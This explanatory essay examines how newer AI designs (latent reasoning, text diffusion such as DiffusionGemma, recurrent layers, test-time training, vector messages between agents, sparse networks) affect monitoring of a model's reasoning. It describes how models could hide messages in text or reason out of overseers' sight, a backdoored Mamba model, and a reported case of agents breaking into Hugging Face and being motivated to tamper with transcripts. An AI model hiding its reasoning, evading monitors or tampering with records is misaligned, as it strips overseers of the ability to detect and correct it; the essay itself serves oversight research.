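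An NLA is more trustworthy when it is used only for auditing, because the model under study doesn't depend on the text and hasn't learned to influence it. Even so, Sheffield and colleagues doubt that tools for reading activations can fully replace a written chain of thought, and they predict that these tools will work less well as models grow. The progress with NLAs is some evidence against that prediction. But an overseer who relies on an NLA has to trust two more models, while written reasoning from an ordinary transformer is part of the calculation itself.

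### Could latent reasoning help alignment?

A few people think that moving reasoning out of words might make AI safer, because training can teach a model to make its written reasoning look good. If a model reasons only in vectors, it produces no flattering written account that people could mistake for its real reasoning.

Another argument came up in the comments on the LessWrong post *neuralese is actually probably good for alignment*. A training program can trace errors back through a chain of vectors but not through a choice of words, so developers might rely less on a reward model, a network that predicts human approval and that other models learn to fool. One commenter replied that training directly on people's scores would teach the model to fool the people instead, which could be worse. The commenter thought the idea might make more sense for a system trained only to make predictions,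 but doubted that tracing errors through vectors would work better than reinforcement learning on written reasoning.

The argument about polished text is right about the danger, but removing the text doesn't remove the incentive behind it. Training would still reward answers and actions that look good, and overseers would have one less way to find out how the model arrived at them. Even an incomplete record of a model's reasoning can reveal deception, and *reflections on neuralese*, also on LessWrong, argues that people now catch a large fraction of language models' deception by reading their reasoning.

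Developers would also lose process supervision, in which they reward good individual steps as well as good results. Process supervision can stop a model from reaching the right answer by an unacceptable route, but only if someone can judge the steps. Developers could train classifiers to evaluate the vectors, as Wang and colleagues suggest for monitoring. But if they used those classifiers as a training signal, the model could learn to score well on them without reasoning any better, which is the same problem that polished text creates. It might even learn this faster than it would with text, because training can adjust every number in a vector slightly but can only replace one word with another.

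The argument does not apply to the full-bandwidth transformer, even if it holds for purely latent models. This design still writes text that training can make look better, but it does part of its reasoning outside that text. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the design makes the chain of thought harder to monitor.

The effects might also spread to models that reason only in words, because developers often train one model to imitate another's output. Sheffield and colleagues worry that a model with deep latent reasoning could learn to hide messages in ordinary-looking text, and that a standard transformer could then learn this by imitation, even if it could never have discovered it alone. They recommend that companies disclose when they use latent-reasoning models to train other models.

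## Text diffusion models

A text diffusion model drafts a whole stretch of text at once and then revises all of it several times, whereas a model that reasons in vectors still writes its answer from left to right. The method comes from image generators, which start with random noise and remove a little of it at each step. Google released a text diffusion model called DiffusionGemma in June 2026 and claimed that it writes four times as fast as conventional models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google open-sources speedy DiffusionGemma text diffusion model* (2026).

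The main attraction of text diffusion models is speed. An ordinary model has to load billions of weights from memory for every token it writes, which takes longer than the arithmetic. According to the newsletter arxiviq's summary of Google's *DiffusionGemma Technical Report*, one DiffusionGemma pass takes about three times as long as an ordinary pass but yields about 20 tokens. The advantage fades once the hardware serves more than about 32 requests at a time, because an ordinary model can then load the weights once for many users.

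### What passes from one step to the next

LLaDA and Dream, two open diffusion models, start with blanks to fill, called masked positions. At each denoising step, the network processes the prompt and every position, including later ones, and gives each blank a probability for every word in its vocabulary. The software then fills some of the blanks. According to *SetCommit* (2026), the standard rule fills the positions where the model is most confident. It scores each position separately, so two words chosen in the same step may not fit together.

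The invented example below shows a model writing a seven-word sentence in three steps, with question marks for blanks. The last column shows what some designs pass from one step to the next in addition to the words.

| Step | Words passed on | Vector passed on for the last position |
|---|---|---|
| Start | ? ? ? ? ? ? ? | Nothing yet |
| 1 | ? ferry ? ? because ? ? | 0.5 "fog", 0.4 "ice", 0.1 other words |
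| 2 | The ferry left ? because of ? | 0.8 "fog", 0.2 "ice" |
| 3 | The ferry left early because of fog | Not needed |

LLaDA and Dream pass only the middle column to the next step. The first step produces "fog" and "ice" as candidates, but the next step receives a blank and has to compute the options again. DiffusionGemma also passes on the vectors, so the next step can continue from the earlier guesses. Plaid, an older design, passes on only noisy versions of the word embeddings, and its intermediate states contain no words.

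This difference determines opaque serial depth, the longest run of serial computation that people can't read. When only words pass between steps, each step starts from readable text, so the depth is that of a single forward pass, however many steps the model takes. Brown-Cohen et al. and Sheffield et al. agree on this but disagree about models that also pass vectors between steps.

### How DiffusionGemma works

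In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall, Chughtai and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared DiffusionGemma with Gemma 4 26B A4B, the ordinary mixture-of-experts model that Google adapted to make it. Both have about 25 billion parameters, about 4 billion of which are active for each token.

DiffusionGemma first processes the prompt and stores its keys and values. It then fills a canvas of 256 positions with random tokens, where LLaDA would use blanks. At each denoising step, the network computes probabilities for all 256 positions, and the software uses them in two ways. It draws a candidate word for each position, and it also computes a vector, called a self-conditioning vector, by mixing the embeddings of all the words in the vocabulary:

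vector(i) = Σ p(i,v) · embedding(v)

Here p(i,v) is the probability of word v at position i. The next step passes this vector through a small learned network and adds the result to the embedding of the word at that position.

The software keeps only the candidate words at the positions where the model is most certain. It measures uncertainty at each position by entropy, which is zero when one word has all the probability. Starting with the most certain position, it accepts candidates as long as their entropies, leaving out the largest, add up to no more than 0.1. If five positions had entropies of 0.01, 0.03, 0.05, 0.2 and 1.5, it would accept the first four, since 0.01 + 0.03 + 0.05 is 0.09. The fifth would get a new random word. The visible word at a rejected position is therefore noise, and only the vector preserves information about the model's prediction there.

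The software repeats this up to 48 times but usually stops after 12 to 16 steps, when the predictions have settled. Hugging Face's *DiffusionGemma* explains that the model then adds the finished canvas to its stored context and starts another. A 1,000-token reply needs four canvases, so DiffusionGemma still writes long texts from left to right, one canvas at a time.

### Depth compared with Gemma

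Engels and colleagues used the depth-counting program that Brown-Cohen and colleagues had released. It gave these upper bounds for a text of 256,000 tokens:

| Model | Upper bound on opaque depth | Compared with Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | 21,235 | 1 |
| DiffusionGemma, if people can read what passes between steps | 23,571 | 1.1 |
| DiffusionGemma, if they can't | 608,016 | 28.6 |

The largest figure assumes all 48 steps. With the usual 12 to 16 steps, it would fall to about a third, or roughly eight to ten times Gemma's depth.

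These ratios are approximate because the program overstates the depth of mixture-of-experts models. It counts the sorting of tokens by expert and the later restoring of their order, which speed up the model but add no real serial reasoning. This probably explains why the program gave Gemma 4 31B, which has no such experts, a bound of only 13,750. Under the study's general formulas, opaque vectors multiply depth by roughly the number of denoising steps.

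### Reading the vectors

DiffusionGemma's vectors are easier to interpret than Coconut's, because each is a mixture of known words in known proportions. But a mixture of 262,144 words could carry a lot of information that no reader would notice, so Engels and colleagues tested how much of it the model needed. At every step and position, they kept only the words with a probability of at least 0.03 (at most 33 words) and spread the remaining probability evenly over the rest of the vocabulary. The model did as well as before on programming tasks, competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions. It did equally well when they kept only the eight most likely words.

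The experiment shows that the model doesn't need the long tail of unlikely words. It doesn't rule out that the model encodes information in the probabilities of the remaining words, since those words kept their exact probabilities. The results are also averages over whole benchmarks, and Engels and colleagues leave open whether particular problems depend on the information they removed.

They then checked whether the surviving words made sense, using 800 prompts from real conversations with chatbots. A word counted as explained if it matched a final word at the same position or within ten places on either side, or was among the 50 words nearest in meaning to one of those final words. With the 0.03 threshold, more than 85 per cent of the words passed, even in the first steps. Common words such as "the" pass easily because they are likely to appear somewhere nearby. But a random word would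 rarely pass, because even 21 different final words with 50 neighbours each would cover less than half a per cent of the vocabulary.

Keeping the top eight words produced many more unexplained words, especially in later steps. By then the model was often nearly certain of one word, and the other seven were probably noise. Engels and colleagues still consider these words a concern for monitoring because they can't rule out hidden reasoning in them.

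### The monitorability tests

Engels and colleagues also ran both models through the open-source monitorability tests by Guan and colleagues. The monitor saw the chain of thought and the answer, but not the intermediate drafts. They found the two models similarly monitorable. They plot the scores on a scale from 0 to 1 but don't list them.

Only six of the twelve tests allowed a comparison. In five others, including one for deliberate underperformance, at least one model responded too little to the change in its prompt. The twelfth measured whether a model would lie about a missing chart, and DiffusionGemma never did. The six usable tests involved hints and suggestions, or which theorems a model had applied, so they provide little evidence about whether a monitor could catch DiffusionGemma being deceptive.

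DiffusionGemma wrote shorter chains of thought than Gemma in every test. Longer chains are usually easier to monitor, so this probably lowered its monitorability scores, which makes their similarity to Gemma's somewhat more impressive. But its answers spanned many canvases, and each new canvas could use the earlier ones only as finished text. The tests may therefore mostly have measured the part of its reasoning that works like an ordinary model's. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that monitorability within a single canvas could be much lower.

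### When readable words don't make an argument

An ordinary chain of thought often shows how the model reached its answer, because each step builds on the ones before it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give an example of how a diffusion model's drafts can fail to show this. If one draft contains "The answer is 8" and the next "The answer is 7", a reader can tell that the model changed its best guess, but not why. The final text might offer a reason that the model wrote only after it had settled on 7.

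Engels and colleagues describe this as a difference between variable transparency, which is understanding each intermediate state, and algorithmic transparency, which is understanding how the model got from one state to the next. They asked DiffusionGemma to say how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800 and then explain its answer. At the third step, the model's prediction was split between a one-digit and a two-digit answer. At the fourth, it favoured 9. Over the next three steps, it worked out the square roots further along the canvas, then went back and changed the answer to 8, which is correct. An ordinary model can't revise an answer it has already written, so someone who assumed the usual order would miss that the explanation at the end helped produce the answer at the beginning.

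In another case, DiffusionGemma had to continue a number sequence, writing "Gold" wherever a number ended in 3. It sometimes wrote the 3, used it to calculate the following numbers, and then replaced it with "Gold". A monitor that saw only the finished text would miss the digit needed for the calculation. This case was harmless, but it shows that the model can use a draft as working memory and then erase it.

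*Neither Parallel Nor Sequential* (Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi, 2026) measured the order in which the model accepts its words, using a correlation that equals 1 for strict left-to-right writing and 0 when order and position are unrelated. The correlation was between 0.43 and 0.60 for mathematics, code, factual questions and open-ended instructions, but about zero for structured data. On mathematics problems, the model accepted an average of about 25 words at a time, so much of the order within the text can't be recovered. In 380 of 600 responses, the model reopened at least one position whose word it had already accepted.

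The drafts can also show things that are missing from a finished chain of thought. If the answer settles in the first step and the justification takes ten more, the model probably came up with the justification after the answer. Engels and colleagues suggest that diffusion models might even be easier to monitor than ordinary ones if monitors could see the likely words from each step. But a monitor would then have to read a lot of text without the help of ordinary sentence order. Over 12 to 16 steps, a canvas of 256 tokens produces 3,072 to 4,096 best guesses, before counting any alternatives.

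Sheffield and colleagues suspect that even models like LLaDA, which pass on only words, will reason much less legibly than ordinary models, especially after heavy reinforcement learning. They considered a stricter rule, under which a forward pass would count as readable only if it produced no more than a small amount of text, such as a sentence, but left it out because they didn't expect it to make much practical difference. Opaque depth may therefore overstate how readable these models' drafts are.

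### Is DiffusionGemma opaque?

The two groups classify DiffusionGemma differently:

| | Engels and colleagues | Sheffield and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Vectors between steps | Largely readable, because a few likely words can replace them | Opaque, because pretraining gave them no clear link to anything people can understand |
| Opaque depth | About 1.1 times Gemma's | High, because it grows with every denoising step |
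| Basis for the decision | Experiments on the trained model | The design and training plan, before training starts |
| Larger models | May be less readable, so developers should repeat the tests | Interpretation will probably work less well |

The disagreement is partly about how to classify designs. Sheffield and colleagues classify a design before training, so no experiment on a finished model could change their classification. They call the work on DiffusionGemma's vectors worthwhile, but their general doubts about reading activations also apply to it.

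Engels and colleagues think DiffusionGemma keeps most of the transparency of ordinary chain of thought, but they warn against extending that finding to other models. DiffusionGemma's vectors stay close to word embeddings because the model builds them from word probabilities. Another design might not build them this way, and a larger canvas would leave room for more reasoning before any text becomes final. They also expect a large amount of reinforcement learning on outcomes could make the vectors much more opaque.

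Brown-Cohen and colleagues explain why training matters. Developers usually train a diffusion model one step at a time, by giving it damaged text and rewarding it for restoring the original, so each step learns to produce something like human writing. If training instead ran several steps and scored only the last, it would also shape the earlier drafts to be useful to the later steps. According to arxiviq, DiffusionGemma's training began with the one-step method but ended with reinforcement learning that rewarded good results from whole sequences of steps. The vectors therefore stayed readable under some of this pressure, but the test was mild because the whole conversion from Gemma used less than a tenth of the original training data.

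A stronger test would repeat the word-filtering experiment on a larger diffusion model after much more reinforcement learning. If the model kept its performance and the surviving words were still guesses at the final text, the case for treating such vectors as readable would be much stronger. If performance dropped sharply, or the words had no clear connection to the text, Sheffield and colleagues' prediction would look right.

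Researchers could also test how much serial reasoning the model does within one canvas by giving it problems that Gemma can solve only with a written chain of thought. If the model solved them without writing out the steps, but failed when the software withheld the vectors, it would be using the extra depth. The most direct evidence about safety would come from deliberately training a model to plan during denoising and leave the plan out of its answer, as Engels and colleagues propose. Researchers could then test whether a monitor with access to the drafts finds the plan they know is there.

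## Memory, learning and messages that people cannot read

The vectors inside a diffusion model last only until the model finishes a stretch of text. Other designs carry unreadable information further, through a whole text, from one conversation to the next, or between models that work together. Developers have practical reasons to want such designs. An ordinary transformer's cache grows with every token the model reads, and the model retains nothing from a conversation after it ends unless the surrounding software saves notes.

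### Recurrent layers

A recurrent layer reads a text one token at a time and keeps a running state of fixed size:

state(t) = f( state(t−1), input(t) )

A recurrent model's state stays the same size, so processing the millionth token takes no more computation than processing the tenth. But each state depends on the one before, and the information passed between them doesn't have to be written out as text. The model can therefore carry out a calculation in its state over many tokens while writing about something else.

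For recurrent networks in general, Brown-Cohen and colleagues give an opaque depth of O((L + T) log D), where L is the number of layers, T the length of the text and D the width of the vectors. An unreadable path can pass through at most L layers and T tokens, and each step takes about log D operations. The formula adds L and T instead of multiplying them because the path can't return to the first layer, unlike in a latent chain of thought.

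For the 60-layer model from the earlier examples, with vectors of width 8,192 and a text of 131,072 tokens, the formula gives (60 + 131,072) × 13, or about 1.7 million. The matching formula for a transformer, L × (log T + log D), gives 1,800. Both formulas leave out constant factors, so they only indicate the scale of the difference.

Mamba, the best-known recent recurrent design, adds far less depth than this because its update is linear. The layer multiplies the old state by one quantity and adds another, and neither depends on the old state:

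state(t) = a(t) · state(t−1) + b(t)

Two such updates in a row are equivalent to a single update of the same form, so a computer can combine them in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on. Suppose a is always 0.5, the state starts at zero and the inputs are 4, 2, 6 and 8. Applying the updates one at a time gives states of 4, 4, 8 and 12. In pairs, the first two updates combine into "multiply by 0.25 and add 4", and the last two into "multiply by 0.25 and add 11". Combining these gives 0.25 × 4 + 11, which is also 12. With 131,072 tokens, this takes 17 rounds of pairing instead of 131,072 steps.

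Opaque depth depends on the shallowest circuit that computes a function, so Sheffield and colleagues rate Mamba only moderately deeper than a comparable transformer, even though in practice it usually runs one token at a time. A general recurrent network has no comparably shallow circuit, because f can apply a new nonlinear change to the state at every step. Mamba's shallow circuit also makes it quick to train. A network with truly serial recurrence would be harder to oversee and slower to train, so developers have a commercial reason to prefer recurrence like Mamba's.

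### Kimi K3

DeltaNets are linear too, but their memory is a matrix, M, that links keys to values. *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) describes the version called Kimi Delta Attention. At each token, the layer lets the old memory fade, checks what value the faded memory returns for the current key, and corrects part of the error:

M(t) = M(t−1)·D(t) + β(t) · [ v(t) − M(t−1)·D(t)·k(t) ] · k(t)ᵀ

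Here k and v are the key and value, and β sets how much of the error to correct. For a key of length one, if the memory returns 0.7 where the value is 1.0, and β is 0.5, the same key will return 0.85 after the update. The matrix D lets different parts of the memory fade at different rates, whereas the earlier Gated DeltaNet applied a single rate to all of it.

Computers can combine these updates in pairs as well, but each combination multiplies whole matrices. For matrices 128 numbers wide, a multiplication takes about 8 levels of gates, so 17 rounds of pairing would add roughly 140 levels to each layer, more than the 86 in a whole layer of the 60-layer transformer.

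Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, uses this design at full scale. According to its announcement, Kimi (2026), it has 2.8 trillion parameters and is available through the company's apps and programming interface. Kimi's model card lists 93 layers, of which 69 use Kimi Delta Attention and 24 use a form of ordinary attention. The growing cache of those 24 layers takes 22.9 gibibytes for a million tokens, about a thirteenth of what Llama 3.1 70B would need, according to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026). The same paper finds that the typical hybrid of 2026 uses full attention in about a quarter of its layers. Qwen3.5, for example, follows every three recurrent layers with one attention layer (*Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models*, 2026).

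Sheffield and colleagues say that depth has grown slowly in open models, with Kimi K3 a recent exception. They find it somewhat concerning for monitoring compared with an ordinary transformer of its size, though probably less so than a model that reached the same depth by stacking layers. That seems right, since much of the added depth goes into combining linear updates, which is a narrower kind of computation than a full layer can do.

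Investigators who have the weights and the full transcript can recompute the recurrent state, just as they can recompute a key–value cache. But the recurrent state is less convenient to examine. A standard cache keeps a separate entry for every token, so an investigator can look up what the model stored at a particular word. In a recurrent layer, every token changes the same matrix, so an investigator can see an earlier state only by replaying the text or using a saved copy.

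### Do interpretability tools still work?

Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, tried three tools made for transformers on two recurrent designs, Mamba and RWKV. One tool was steering, in which they took the average difference between a model's activations when it showed a behaviour and when it didn't, then added that difference to the activations as the model ran. At about 3 billion parameters, steering changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15 in Mamba and 0.2 in a transformer trained on the same data. It had little effect on sycophancy or refusal in either model. In a larger pair, RWKV responded less than Llama 2 on some behaviours but more consistently.

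They also used the tuned lens, which trains a small translator for each layer to turn that layer's vectors into a prediction of the next word. The predictions improved steadily from layer to layer, as they do in transformers.

The third test is the most relevant to oversight. The researchers fine-tuned Mamba to give systematically wrong answers whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. They then trained linear probes only on prompts with "Alice", where the model answered correctly. On hard questions in prompts with "Bob", the better probes still picked out the right answer, scoring above 0.7, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The model evidently represented the right answer while giving a wrong one, and a tool developed on transformers could detect that right answer.

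These results are encouraging, but they mostly concern a part of the network that the two architectures share. Mamba's layers, like a transformer's, add their results to a running sum. The lens and the probes read that sum, not the recurrent state, which carries information from earlier text to later text. Paulo and colleagues did show that people can influence the state directly. They computed the difference between RWKV's states after "Use French" and "Write in English", added half of it to the state just before the model answered a request for a story about dogs, and got the story in French. However, changing a state in a known direction is much easier than listing what it contains.

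Later work studies the recurrent state directly. *WriteSAE* (2026) adapts sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into a larger set of simpler features, to recurrent state. *A Circuit, Not The Circuit* (2026) argues that researchers can't trace one behaviour of the state in Mamba-2 to a unique set of components. Transformers have the same problem. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that several explanations of a network can fit all the available evidence, even after careful experiments. It also describes how researchers in the 1990s could represent a recurrent network's decisions as a finite-state machine by sorting its hidden vectors into distinct states. Such a simple description is unlikely to be possible for Kimi K3.

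### Notes and stored vectors

A recurrent state normally disappears at the end of a conversation. Current systems mostly keep information for longer by saving it as text. Kimi K3 is designed to receive its earlier reasoning back from the software, word for word, at every turn. Its model card gives the example of a user who asks for three random numbers. The model lists five in its reasoning and gives the first three in its answer. When the user asks for the other two, the model should be able to name them, because they are in the saved reasoning. An overseer who reads that text can see where the two numbers came from, and could change or delete them.

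A future system might save activations instead of written notes and feed them into later conversations. This could preserve details that a summary would lose, and the model wouldn't have to reread long notes. But the saved file would contain numbers that an overseer couldn't read directly. Removing a fact would also be harder than deleting a sentence from notes, because someone would first have to find where the vectors encode it.

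Stored vectors add opaque depth when the model can read from a store, work on what it finds without writing out its work as text, and put the result back. Each such round can add the depth of another forward pass. Caching a long document so that the model needn't process it twice doesn't add opaque depth in this way, because the cached vectors are computed from text that people can read.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore conclude that the size of the model and the length of the text no longer set any bound. Counting every call to the model or every write to memory could give one, but they expect it to be too high to be reassuring. Text notes avoid this problem because people can read them, so the count restarts at each note.

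How much this matters depends partly on speed. Sheffield and colleagues worry less about opaque memory than about latent reasoning within an answer, because the loop through memory is slower. They discuss an alternative measure that would exempt loops that take a day or a week per step. At one step a day, 1,000 steps would take nearly three years. However, a memory store shared by thousands of running copies could go through 1,000 steps in an afternoon, so the exemption would have to depend on how the system is used.

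### Models that learn while in use

The correction step in Kimi Delta Attention is already a small piece of learning: it adjusts a matrix to reduce an error, in the same direction that gradient descent would. Test-time training applies the idea to the network's own weights. Researchers call the simplest form dynamic evaluation. As the model reads a text, it predicts each word, measures its error and adjusts its weights:

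W(new) = W(old) − η · ∇loss(W(old))

∇loss is the gradient, the direction in which the error rises fastest, and η sets the step size. After reading half of a long report, the model has become slightly better at predicting similar reports. It can keep some of what it read in its weights instead of in a growing cache.

*End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon and colleagues, 2025) adds a second level of learning. As Sheffield and colleagues explain, an outer training loop chooses the starting weights so that weight updates during use help as much as possible. It does this by tracing errors back through many successive updates. Google's Nested Learning, also from 2025, pursues continual learning more broadly by treating a model as a set of learning processes that update at different rates.

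When a model updates its weights as it runs, information can pass from one token to the next without appearing in the written text. An error measured at the top of the network can change the weights that the first layer uses on the next token. Sheffield and colleagues think a suitable set of weights could in principle send the entire top-layer state back to the bottom this way. They therefore count weight updates within a single run as opaque steps.

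They are less worried about dynamic evaluation than about the two-level kind. Training for dynamic evaluation never rewards the model for producing useful updates, so the model has no obvious way to learn to store its reasoning in them. The outer loop of Tandon and colleagues' method does reward useful updates. Even so, updates are usually much rarer than tokens. If the 60-layer model updated its weights every 1,024 tokens, a text of 131,072 tokens would involve 128 updates. Assuming that tracing the error back is about as deep as the forward pass, the total depth would be roughly 1.3 million levels, compared with 676 million if the model fed a vector back at every token.

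### Testing a model that keeps changing

Developers can also update a model between conversations, for example by training it every night on the day's work. Sheffield and colleagues don't count these updates towards opaque depth, because they regard them as something the company does to the model and not as part of its reasoning. That is sensible for their measure, but it means a model can have low opaque depth and still differ from the one that testers approved.

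Updating a model's weights to better predict recent text does not inherently preserve its other behavior, such as a tendency to refuse dangerous requests. A user who supplies much of that text could also deliberately steer the updates. How far alignment would drift depends on the data, the size of the updates and how resistant the originally trained behavior is to change, so a developer would have to measure the drift for each system.

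The overseer's tools may go out of date along with the test results. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that steering vectors often work less well on tasks that differ from those used to make them, and that such tools raise no error when they fail. These failures occur even when the model's weights stay fixed. If the weights change too, the direction that a deception probe was fitted to in March may represent something else by June. The survey also gives the example of a model that develops a backup after a developer removes the circuit behind a deceptive behaviour. A model that keeps learning has more opportunities to develop one.

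There are three obvious precautions, and each has a cost:

- Developers can freeze most of the network and let only a small, separate set of weights change, which they can reset after each conversation. This limits how far the model can drift, but also how much it can learn. A small set of weights may still be enough to change what the frozen part does.
- They can log the updates. When the updates follow only from the text, as in dynamic evaluation, the original weights and the transcript are enough to replay them. If many users' conversations feed into one update, investigators also need the data, their order and the settings, or else saved copies of the weights. A copy of a model with 7 billion parameters takes about 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per number.
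- They can repeat the tests after a set number of updates and go back to an earlier copy if the results get worse. The survey recommends continuous checks of interpretability tools on live data, with behavioural safeguards alongside them.

Repeated testing is the most important of these because it can catch problems that nobody predicted from the design, but it is also the hardest to keep up. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) suggests that outside experts review companies' evidence about every six months, and perhaps whenever a new architecture greatly increases depth. That interval is reasonable for a model with fixed weights, but a model that learns every night would change about 180 times between reviews, so most of the testing would have to be automatic.

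### Messages between models

Companies increasingly run many copies of a model together, and the copies usually coordinate in text. Writing and reading text takes time, and the text leaves out most of what the sender computed. Two designs from 2025 replace these text messages. Cache-to-Cache trains a small network to convert one model's key–value cache into a form that a different model can use. In LatentMAS, agents reason in vectors and pass on their caches, so only the last agent has to write an answer. Both papers report higher accuracy and faster answers than with text messages.

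A 200-token message takes up about a kilobyte as text, but Llama 2 7B's cache for it holds 52 million numbers, or about 105 megabytes at 16 bits each. If the sender wrote ordinary text and the company kept it, an investigator could still read the words and recompute the cache. If the sender reasoned in vectors, the transcript might contain only a question to the first agent and an answer from the last, without showing how the agents divided the work or what they agreed to leave out.

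Opaque serial depth can miss this change. When one agent reads another's cache, each layer typically uses what the same layer of the other agent stored, as it would within a single long text, so the longest chain of steps hardly grows. Redwood Research acknowledges this and asks companies to say separately whether their agents share caches, exchange other latent messages or keep common memories in vectors. Sheffield and colleagues propose a second measure, the total computation that a group of models can do without passing through readable text. By that measure, a single model that reasons in vectors is close to an ordinary one, since a transformer already does much of its work in parallel and unseen. A thousand agents linked by vectors would score about a thousand times higher.

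In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, METR, an organisation that tests AI models, published an investigation of how the agents had behaved, reasoned and collaborated. Such an investigation is much easier when agents leave records that people can read. Sheffield and colleagues point out that models involved in the attack were motivated to tamper with their transcripts. Agents with that motive would have an obvious use for a channel that people can't read.

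Sheffield and colleagues think developers should avoid linking agents in this way even if they can't avoid deep latent reasoning within each agent. Building a model that reasons well in vectors may take a lot of research and engineering, but connecting several such models afterwards may be very easy.

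## Networks built so that their workings can be traced

Even a transformer that writes out all its long chains of reasoning does a lot of computation within each forward pass that people can't follow. Some researchers try to interpret this computation after training, using tools such as natural language autoencoders. Others change the network before or during training so that it is easier to interpret afterwards.

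### Why ordinary networks are hard to read

A network's weights describe everything it computes, so in principle people could learn how it works by reading them. *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) compares the weights to a compiled computer program and the activations to the program's variables. A line of code only makes sense to someone who knows what its variables stand for, and people mostly don't know what a language model's activations stand for.

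Neurons, the individual units in the middle of each feed-forward block, are the obvious candidates for variables. Some have a clear meaning, but many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. Elhage and colleagues describe a neuron in an image model that responds to cats' heads, cats' paws and the fronts of cars. Polysemantic neurons are especially common in language models.

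The leading explanation is superposition. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in German". There are far more useful features than neurons, so the network gives each feature its own pattern across many neurons. Suppose a network has two neurons and three features:

- A = (1, 0)
- B = (−0.5, 0.87)
- C = (−0.5, −0.87)

To test for a feature, the next layer multiplies the activations by that feature's pattern and adds up the results. If only A is present, the test gives 1 for A and −0.5 for each of the others. A ReLU turns the negative numbers into zero, so the network recovers the right answer even though the first neuron is used in all three patterns. If A and B occur together, their tests each give only 0.5. This interference does little harm when features seldom occur together, and it is weaker in vectors with thousands of numbers, which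 can hold a huge number of nearly independent patterns. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated the effect in very small networks.

The number of connections also makes tracing harder. In Llama 2 7B, each neuron reads from all 4,096 numbers in the vector at its position and writes to all 4,096. Almost none of the weights on these connections is exactly zero, so someone who traces a result backwards soon reaches every part of the network.

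### Keeping most weights at zero

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tackled both problems in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* by training small transformers with very few connections. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was non-zero. A neuron with only a few inputs can't easily mix many features.

After every training update, the program kept the weights with the largest magnitudes in each matrix and set the rest to zero. It started with dense matrices and reduced the number of non-zero weights over the first half of training. A weight set to zero could return if a later update made it large enough, so the model could still change which connections it used. The researchers also limited activations so that about a quarter could be non-zero at any point.

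The researchers trained the models on Python code and wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible next tokens. To isolate the part of a model that does a task, a separate program searched for the smallest set of nodes that could still do the task well. A node here is a neuron or a single number that a layer reads or writes. The program fixed every other node at its average value, so it carried no information about the current input. The remaining nodes and the non-zero weights between them formed the circuit.

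One task was to close a string in Python with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections, and works in two steps:

- In the first feed-forward block, one neuron becomes positive at any opening quotation mark. Another becomes positive at a double mark and negative at a single one.
- In layer 10, an attention head uses the first signal as its key and the second as its value. It therefore attends to the opening mark, copies its type to the current position and makes the matching closing mark more likely.

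The main components of this circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the task uses 9 of them. Gao and colleagues think they could have understood the circuit without choosing the task in advance. They are less hopeful about another circuit, which decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two and whose main components have 283 connections.

The bracket circuit also led to a testable prediction that the model would mistake a long nested list for a flat one. An attention head averages a signal for open brackets over all the text so far, and a later head treats a high average as a sign of a nested list. Two open brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two in 100 tokens give only 0.02, which is lower than the 0.1 from one bracket in 10 tokens. The complete model did mistake long nested lists for flat ones, and so did dense models of similar ability.

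Gao and colleagues compared a sparse and a dense model with about the same prediction error on ordinary code. The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller on average. Removing a circuit while leaving the rest of the model in place badly damaged performance on its task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

### The cost, and the attempt to reach dense models

Sparse models need between 100 and 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both in training and in use. Graphics chips get most of their speed from multiplying large, regular blocks of numbers. Nvidia's H100, for example, can do about 989 trillion operations a second in its matrix units but only about 60 trillion elsewhere. Scattered non-zero weights don't fit the matrix units well, so the hardware either multiplies a lot of zeros or uses its slower circuits. Better software could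 reduce the penalty, but Gao and colleagues don't expect weight-sparse models ever to be as efficient as dense ones, or to be among the most capable models.

For a model of a given size, making the weights sparser also made it worse at predicting code. A wider model with the same number of non-zero weights was both more capable and easier to interpret, so larger models improve the trade-off. But Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* still lists this problem as unsolved in November 2026. Training on more text didn't help either, since it improved the models' predictions but generally made their circuits larger.

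Since companies will go on using dense models, Gao and colleagues tried to link a sparse model to a dense one. They trained the sparse model together with small "bridges" that convert the activations of one model into those of the other at every layer. The training aimed to preserve the dense model's usual predictions even when the calculation started in one model and finished in the other.

In a test on a string that opened with a double quotation mark, the researchers changed the sparse model's signal for the type of mark to "single" and translated the change into the dense model's activations. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. A similar change on a task about colons had a weaker effect. Both models had only four layers, and the researchers call these results preliminary.

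*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) starts from an existing language model instead of training a new one from scratch. Standard attention gives every earlier token at least a tiny weight. The method replaces it with a version that can switch connections off completely, then trains the model further to remove as many connections as possible without making predictions worse. This makes attention sparse but leaves the dense feed-forward blocks as they were.

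### Whether a small circuit is the real mechanism

The search for a small circuit could itself create a tidy mechanism that the complete model doesn't use. In February 2026, Drori replicated the main results on simple English stories, but argued in the LessWrong post *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* that such circuits can be misleading. The search found circuits with low error even on a nonsense task, where there should have been no real mechanism to find. Other circuits lacked attention patterns that were important in the complete model, or contained a node whose role changed once the search had removed its neighbours. Some circuits also failed to generalise in the same way as the complete model.

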